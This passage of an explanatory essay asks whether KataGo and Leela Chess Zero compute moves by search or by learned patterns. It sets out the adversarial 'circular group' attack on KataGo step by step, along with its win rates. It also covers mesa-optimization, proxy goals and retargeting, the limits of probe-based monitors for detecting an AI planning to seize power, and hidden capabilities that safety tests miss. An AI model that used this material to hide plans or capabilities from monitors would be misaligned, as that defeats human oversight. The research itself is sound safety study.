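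KataGo can also move information faster than one point per layer. At a few places in the network, it computes the average and maximum of a channel over the whole board and sends the results to every point. This carries information across the board at once, but only as a summary, while the network needs the exact position of a stone to read a ladder.

KataGo's developer has described the main difficulty with ladders as learning that distant stones, across empty space, could matter at all. Supplying liberty counts didn't help much, but the ladder inputs nearly eliminated common ladder mistakes. They also made the program slightly worse in rare positions where a player should chase a broken ladder anyway because the forcing moves kill something at the other end. When the inputs already mark a ladder as failing, the search is less likely to follow it.

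The ladder inputs also don't give KataGo a general ability to follow long, repetitive sequences. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, built a position in which Black can always win by following one simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects them. Otherwise, Black connects any other two groups. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers suspect this is because Black has to follow the rule for a long time without a mistake.

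### The circular group

Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it won all 1,048 games in which KataGo did not search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

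The attacker lets KataGo take a large lead and build a chain that forms a closed loop around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could save the chain with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A strong Go player on the team learned the method from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since used it against several other Go programs.

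KataGo's network doesn't play out the capture in these positions, since doing so would reveal the danger. KataGo's external search often misses the danger too, probably because the network rates the chain as safe and gives the necessary moves low priority.

### Counting around a loop

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed that a convolutional network could count a chain's liberties by passing running totals between neighbouring stones. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and one from its western neighbour. It passes four to the west and two to the east, and the chain's total is five. This works for any chain that branches like a tree.

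In a loop, the totals return to where they started, and the procedure doesn't mark them as already counted. In a loop of 12 stones with three liberties, a total travelling in one direction would reach three after one lap, six after two and nine after three. Three laps take 36 layers, and the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has about 80, so the chain would look much safer than it is.

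Wu thinks the network probably makes the same mistake with *eyes*, the enclosed empty points that keep a chain alive. An opponent can't capture a chain with two separate eyes, so a network that counted part of one eye several times would treat a doomed chain as permanently safe. This explanation may fit the games better than a miscount of liberties. KataGo receives exact liberty counts up to three as inputs, so a simple miscount should correct itself once a chain is down to three liberties, but KataGo often stays confident for longer than that.

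In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu argued that KataGo's pattern of errors supports his account. KataGo solves similar problems without a large loop but consistently fails when there is one.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly with pairs of nearly identical positions. Changing or moving one or two stones broke the loop but left the best move and the fate of every chain unchanged. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 reacted strongly to the loop. They were also the channels that differed most in a later KataGo network that had trained on such positions. When the loop was already broken in both boards, these channels didn't stand out. This is good evidence that the loop itself causes the misjudgement. But the researchers didn't patch the channels, and they note that the error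 may begin earlier in the network. Nobody seems to have observed the repeated counting itself.

### Attempts at a fix

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include positions with loops, in about 0.08% of its games. By May 2023, the original attacker won only about 6% of games against the new network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move. In a sample game, the loop had moved from the corner to the middle of one side.

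*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network, which searched 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data. Another attacker, which builds a larger, oblong loop, then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when the network searched 65,536 positions per move.

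The researchers also trained the attacker and defender in turn over several rounds. *Adversarial policies in Go*, their project's website, reports that this stopped the original attacker but not new ones. One new attacker, trained with 26% as much computation as the defender, won 90% of its games.

They also replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new program was just short of superhuman strength when it searched 32,768 positions per move, and the original attack still worked against it. KataGo's most recent major release also supports transformers, described there as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. There seems to be no published test of whether these newer networks still misjudge loops.

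### A broken procedure or missing patterns

Wu's account explains why the errors concentrate on loops and why the network always overestimates the chain's safety. If the network had just seen too few unusual positions, its mistakes should be more varied. The network therefore seems to use a local procedure that works on nearly every chain in normal play but fails on loops.

The transformer result weakens this account a little, because a transformer can compare distant points directly and has less need to pass totals from stone to stone. It could still learn to pass them, since a stone's neighbours are the natural place to look for the rest of its chain. But the result suggests that part of the cause is something both designs share, such as self-play training, in which large loops almost never occur.

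Rare training examples and a faulty procedure can both explain the failures, because training will not correct a procedure that fails only on loops if loops are rare. After KataGo was trained on loops of one kind, it handled those but still failed on loops of a different size or in a different place. It seems to have learned a set of exceptions instead of a correct way to count, much as p.b. imagined a chess network learning the cases where a sacrifice fails.

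Large chains that don't form loops also cause trouble. About 40% of the way through its training, Wang and colleagues' attacker was beating KataGo, playing without search, by capturing large chains that were mostly not loops. This almost never worked when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Leela Zero sometimes failed to notice that a large, sprawling chain had only one liberty left. KataGo's developer took the Leela Zero cases as a sign that these networks learn layers of rules of thumb rather than a general and correct algorithm. His counting mechanism could be one of these rules.

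A direct test would be to block information flow through one stone of a loop inside the network while leaving the board unchanged. If the repeated counting is real, the network should then correctly evaluate the chain as weak.

### What carries over to chess

The Go studies mostly concern convolutional networks, so their details don't transfer to Leela Chess Zero's transformer. Attention can connect opposite corners of a chessboard in one layer, so the distance to a blocking piece doesn't limit how early in the network the answer can be computed. The early signal in channel 118 is informative mainly because the Go network does have that limit. Chess also has few tactics that repeat the same step a dozen times, and capturing pieces changes the board in ways that placing stones in a ladder doesn't.

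The two programs are more alike in their training. Both learn to imitate a search, and neither has to search internally to do it. Training that rewards good moves also rewards a shortcut that usually works, and the ladder shows that such a shortcut can be a fairly general algorithm that doesn't involve future moves. Some of Leela's apparent look-ahead could be of this kind. In the knight sacrifice on g6, the network might check from the current position whether any black piece covers h4 or can block on the h-file.

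The chess results from Leela are better evidence that a network represents future moves than the Go results are, even though the chess lines are much shorter. Jenner and colleagues found that the heads for a particular type of piece matter at the square where that piece will land, and that L12H12 links that square to the present move. In contrast, a diagonal scan for ladders needs no information about any particular later move.

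Chess has one fairly close relative of the ladder, the race between a lone pawn running for promotion and the enemy king chasing it. A player can count the moves, or picture a square with the pawn's remaining path as one side and check whether the king can step inside it. The two methods give the same answer in simple positions. Researchers could test whether Leela needs more layers for longer races, and whether it still gets the right answer when an obstacle in the king's way makes the square method fail.

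## What each reading implies for arguments about mesa-optimization

The dispute over Leela bears on an older argument in AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which they called a *mesa-optimizer*. They worried that it might pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. They also suggested that a network able to play chess well without a search program would plausibly have to become a mesa-optimizer.

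### Leela and the definition of a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options, such as moves or plans, for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low error, and they call it the *base optimizer*. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs a search of its own, and its *mesa-objective* is the objective that search uses to score options. Developers directly choose the base objective, which is the one used in training, but not the mesa-objective, which results from training.

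Whether a system is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything, although its designer was optimizing. So strong play alone doesn't make a chess network a mesa-optimizer.

Leela running with its usual search program clearly fits the definition of an optimizer, but people wrote that search, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer. The network would be a mesa-optimizer only if it did something similar to that search by itself in a single forward pass.

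There is some evidence that Leela represents a space of options. In Cruz's positions with two good lines, it holds information about the follow-ups to both candidate moves. The evidence that it searches this space is weaker. Information about future moves affects its choice of the present move, but no experiment has shown that it ranks lines by how they end.

The evidence for an explicit objective is the weakest. Leela's value output estimates the chances of winning, but Leela computes it from the last layer at the same time as the policy output, so the choice of move can't depend on it. A search inside the network would need its own measure of success in an earlier layer. No study of Leela seems to have found one, though Jenner and colleagues didn't look for one explicitly.

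The forgotten puzzles, in which a middle layer ranks the solution first but the full network plays something else, also count against a single objective that guides Leela's choices. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of them, the value output rates the position after the solution above the position after the move Leela plays. If the network chose moves by searching for positions that it rates highly, it should rarely make this mistake. (These are puzzles that Leela gets wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often its moves and evaluations conflict in general.)

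A mesa-optimizer inside Leela might not represent winning at all. Hubinger and colleagues expect that mesa-optimizers will often pursue proxies, which are simpler goals that usually correlate with the base objective. With a proxy, the network doesn't have to compute how each feature of a situation affects the final result. Leela's network could search for lines that win material or trap the king, and it would still fit the definition if it compared lines by these measures. Researchers who looked only for a representation of winning could miss such a search. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the definition is hard to apply, because nobody has a general and precise account of what counts as an optimizer. On the present evidence, Leela's network uses information about future moves, but it isn't known to be a mesa-optimizer.

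### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might produce a search. The first concerns variety. Suppose that a network will face N different situations, and each needs its own way of playing. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to halve the number of remaining options. Finding a network that can apply x bits of its own in each situation costs f(x) bits. Training spreads the rest of its budget across all N situations, so each situation receives

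(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. For example, let P be 1,000 bits, and let it cost 200 bits to find a search that supplies 10 bits in each situation, enough to pick one option out of about 1,000. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without the search and 80 + 10 = 90 bits with it. With 1,000 situations, each gets 1 bit without the search and 10.8 bits with it. In this example, search wins once there are more than 20 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and use it only to sketch why a varied task might favour search.

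Their second reason is compression. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, and a search can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. A program that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of the turns through one long maze, so training on a single maze might produce a general maze-solver if the pressure for simplicity is strong enough. Tree search guided by rules of thumb works well in chess, Go and shogi, despite their vast numbers of positions.

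Hubinger and colleagues thought that, given reasonable limits on computation, an agent trained to play chess with a *deep Q-network* would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Such a network estimates the value of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

Researchers have since built networks close to this description. DeepMind's searchless networks rate each legal move, and Leela's policy network plays far better than most amateurs with one forward pass per move. If Leela mostly recalls motifs, the guess looks wrong, because training on a task that seemed ideal for search produced mainly stored patterns. If Leela has a reusable look-ahead step, the guess was partly right. Even then, the evidence shows look-ahead along a few short lines, not a tree search with its own objective.

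A likely weakness in the argument is its assumption that every situation needs its own way of playing. N is enormous if it counts chess positions, but much smaller if it counts motifs and their exceptions, and training can then tune the network's response to each. The compression argument has a similar problem. A stock of motifs takes up far more space than a short search program, but Leela's roughly 100 million parameters may have left enough room that training put little pressure on it to find the shorter solution.

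The usual reply is that Leela was an unlikely place for a search to develop. Hubinger and colleagues themselves list several conditions that would make a mesa-optimizer less likely:

- **A limit on running time.** If a network has little time to compute, training does better to work out useful rules in advance. Leela has 15 layers and uses each of them once.
- **No memory between steps.** A network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to search. The Sokoban networks, which reuse their layers, show clearer signs of planning than Leela does.
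- **A search program outside the network.** If the engine already searches, a second search inside the network adds less.
- **Gradual training.** Training changes the weights in small steps, and each step has to improve the result. A new exception to a motif helps at once, whereas half a search procedure may not help at all.

The limit on running time is probably the most important. The outside search seems less important because it helps Leela in play but not in training, where the network has to predict the result of a search that, as Jenner and colleagues note, an earlier model ran. A network that could search internally would predict that result better, so this training rewards internal search if the network can fit it in.

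This reply partly saves the argument, but it also limits how far the chess results apply to other systems. A language model that writes out its reasoning reuses all its layers for each word, so the number of layers restricts it much less. Sandmann and colleagues describe such models as guiding a search over possible chains of thought. If Leela mostly recalls patterns in one pass, that would be weak evidence about what those models do over thousands of words.

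### How each kind of network would fail

The main danger Hubinger and colleagues describe is a network whose abilities carry over to new situations but whose goal does not. Their example is an agent that is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In training, looking for doors and looking for red things give the same result. If the agent has learned to look for red things, it will navigate skilfully to some other red object in a maze with blue doors.

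A chess version might search for lines that win material. This works in most games because the player with more material usually wins. But the network might also find a line that captures the opponent's last mobile piece and leaves their king with no legal moves but not in check, which is stalemate and a draw. The network would be competently pursuing the wrong goal, and deeper search would make it better at this.

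A network that relied on recalled motifs would more often fail through incompetence. It might sacrifice a knight on g6 even though a bishop can drop back to h6 and block the mate. The transformer's poor moves on boards crowded with knights and KataGo's misjudgement of looped groups look more like this kind of failure. Neither network seems to be working skilfully towards some other result.

But the two kinds of failure overlap, because a network can fail in a consistent direction without searching. An observer who saw only Leela's moves in the forgotten puzzles, where its late layers favour safe play, might conclude that it had the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a goal inferred this way the *behavioural objective*, and distinguish it from the mesa-objective because a system can have the first without the second. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient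 for a system to have coherent goals.

Incompetent failures can also be serious, as the attacks on KataGo show. A network that relies on recalled patterns may still pursue a bad goal competently in familiar situations if training rewarded that. The recall reading is therefore less reassuring about familiar situations than about those far from training, where a network without a general search is less likely to find new and effective ways to reach a wrong goal.

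### Replacing the goal of a search

Some alignment researchers think learned search could make a network easier to align. A search is *retargetable* if it looks for ways to reach whatever goal it is given, as a route planner does with any destination. If a trained network contained such a search, researchers could use interpretability tools to find where it stores its goal, sometimes called a "goal slot", and replace that goal with the intended one. They would then not have to rely on training to produce the right goal.

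The proposal needs a network that relies mainly on a general search, stores its goal separately, and represents the intended goal in a form that could be put in the same place. Leela seems to fail at least the second condition. If its tendency to win is spread over thousands of patterns that training kept because they led to good results, there is no single component to replace, and changing the goal would mean relearning many of the patterns.

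Jenner thought less of his own results from a safety perspective, and he gave a major reason in the post accompanying the paper. He wrote that most safety arguments about learned search concern a compact objective or a general-purpose, retargetable search, and that it seemed quite unlikely to him that Leela has one. Getting a simple example of learned search to study and finding out whether search arises naturally each made up only about 10% of his motivation. In the paper, he and his colleagues are a little more hopeful and suggest that Leela might be a promising test bed for the risks of mesa-optimization in toy settings. Leela could be useful for testing methods of detecting planning, but without an identifiable objective it is a poor place to study what happens when a network's objective is wrong.

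Even a conventional chess engine is only partly retargetable. If a programmer changed Stockfish's goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the engine would play much worse. Its rules for deciding which lines to skip were tuned for winning, and its stored endgame solutions would be no use. The same would apply to a search inside Leela. The piece-movement heads that Jenner and colleagues found could help with any goal, because they reflect how pieces move, but features that respond to an exposed king would mainly help with winning.

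Retargeting is also limited if a network can consider only a few lines in one pass, because its play then depends mostly on which lines it considers. The old goal has already shaped that choice, so a network given a new goal would only choose among moves that suited the old one. A retargeted Leela might pick the best of three attacking moves for its new goal but never consider a quiet move that served that goal better.

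Two experiments come close to retargeting. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela towards more aggressive play, and Bush and colleagues made a Sokoban network follow a different route. The first adjusted a preference and the second replaced a plan, but neither gave the network a new goal. Researchers could learn more by fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, as p.b. proposed, and checking which weights changed. If Leela stored its goal in one place, a small change there might be enough. If it relied on motifs, we would expect changes throughout the network.

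### The "bag of heuristics" view

Some people doubt that networks will ever divide neatly into a search and a goal. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, posted on LessWrong in October 2024, argues a strong version of this view. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learns from its training data, such as a look-up or an if-then rule. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their results. The author claims that this is a useful description of everything a neural network does and, with less confidence, that learning and combining more heuristics is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond.

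The post quotes an earlier statement of this view by Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher. Shah thought systems trained by reinforcement learning looked like a grab bag of heuristics, which would become more general as AI improved. But he didn't expect the systems to "decompose naturally into an objective function, a world model, and search". If he is right, even very capable systems will often not fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer, and they will have no goal slot to find.

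The author cites the debate about Leela without taking a side. The author says that if Leela learned specialised patterns, L12H12 only moves information between present and future squares within those patterns. Either way, the author expects that researchers can break Leela's computation down into heuristics, and guesses that a single forward pass might involve between a thousand and a million of them.

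The main weakness of this view, which the author admits, is that it can fit almost any result. A large enough collection of simple functions can carry out any computation, including a tree search, so a bag of heuristics could produce any behaviour, including the kinds that worry safety researchers. The author also warns that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so the evidence will tend to favour them. The author falls back on the narrower claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics and how they combine. A commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because logic gates are easy to understand one at a time but a computer built from millions of them is not. Another suggestion in the comments was to limit how many other heuristics each one may depend on, which would at least make the claim testable.

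In this broad sense, the view doesn't conflict with look-ahead in Leela. L12H12 copies information from one square to another when a certain pattern of captures is present. This simple function may also be one step in looking ahead. Arguments about mesa-optimization depend on whether such steps combine into a general procedure.

The discussion under the post included an example from language models. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded shifts of 13 places unusually well, probably because that cipher is common online, which suggests memorisation. It also decoded small shifts better than large ones, which suggests that it repeats a small step and makes more errors as the number of steps grows. The post's author replied that a set of heuristics, each moving a letter by one place, would give the same result if the network could chain only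 a limited number of them. The two sides then seem to be describing the same mechanism in different words.

The cipher test works because one shift can be both long and common. Length and frequency are harder to separate in chess, because long combinations tend to be rare in real games.

Recent work on Leela has also moved towards a mixed account. Sandmann and colleagues group the evidence of look-ahead in Leela with the Sokoban and tree-climbing networks as cases of learned algorithms, and contrast these with the finding that language models do arithmetic with many small rules. They place their own results in between, proposing that an algorithm finds solutions and heuristics override it. Only the heuristics are well established, because the tests on the forgotten puzzles can't distinguish an algorithm from a recalled pattern.

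### Reading plans from inside a network

The Leela results may have another use that doesn't require a network to have an explicit objective, since a probe can read the rook's move to h4 whether Leela calculated it or recalled it. A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues hoped that similar methods would work on future AI systems capable of sophisticated planning in the real world. Researchers could then read the future actions that explain a system's present ones and find out whether it was planning to seize power. Jenner agreed that an explicit objective might matter less for this purpose than he had suggested.

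A network that recalls plans can mostly form only the kinds of plans that occurred in its training, so a monitor trained on similar examples has a fair chance of recognising them. A network with a general search could form a plan unlike any in the monitor's training examples. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal would then be most dangerous in the systems that are hardest to monitor.

Jenner gave several reasons why success with Leela might not carry over to other systems. Chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, and even in chess the mechanism seems much rarer outside the selected puzzles. Chess also has well-defined states and moves, so researchers know what to look for inside the network, while a system acting in the real world would have a much messier picture of its surroundings. Researchers can also use stronger engines to find out why a move is correct, which gave the group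 the right answers for training its probes. For a realistic system, there may be no examples where anyone knows for certain why it acted as it did.

The Sokoban studies suggest a partial way around this last problem. They trained probes to predict what the network would do next, using its later moves as the correct answers. Researchers could do the same with any system that acts over many steps. But this would work poorly for a plan that the system carries out only in rare circumstances, because the training examples would contain few or no cases of it.

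Even in chess, reading a future move from a network does not reveal the network's objective. Jenner pointed out that his group's results could not show whether Leela's objective is to win or something else that usually coincides with winning. He was reasonably optimistic that a lot more work could answer this for Leela. In the interview with Filan, he called the findings "unusually clean" and expected planning in a language model to look quite different. He also said that the project probably had little effect on the risk of an AI catastrophe. That seems fair for the results themselves, although the general methods for detecting and locating planning that he also hoped for could have a larger effect.

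In the forgotten puzzles, probes can often read the third move of a winning line even though Leela doesn't play the first. A monitor that reported this line as the network's plan would mispredict its next move. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network isn't enough to predict its behaviour. Researchers would also need to know what else contributes to the output and how strongly, which is much harder than locating one mechanism.

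The same result is also worrying, because a network that gives a wrong answer may still be able to find the right one. Steering Leela towards riskier play recovered most of the forgotten solutions. Sandmann and colleagues connect this to concerns that deployed AI systems may have hidden capabilities, which could appear in unfamiliar situations or when someone deliberately tries to bring them out. They cite similar findings in language models, where a middle layer holds the correct answer and later layers replace it with a wrong one taken from misleading examples or chosen to please the user. A safety test that checked only final answers would underestimate what such a model can do.
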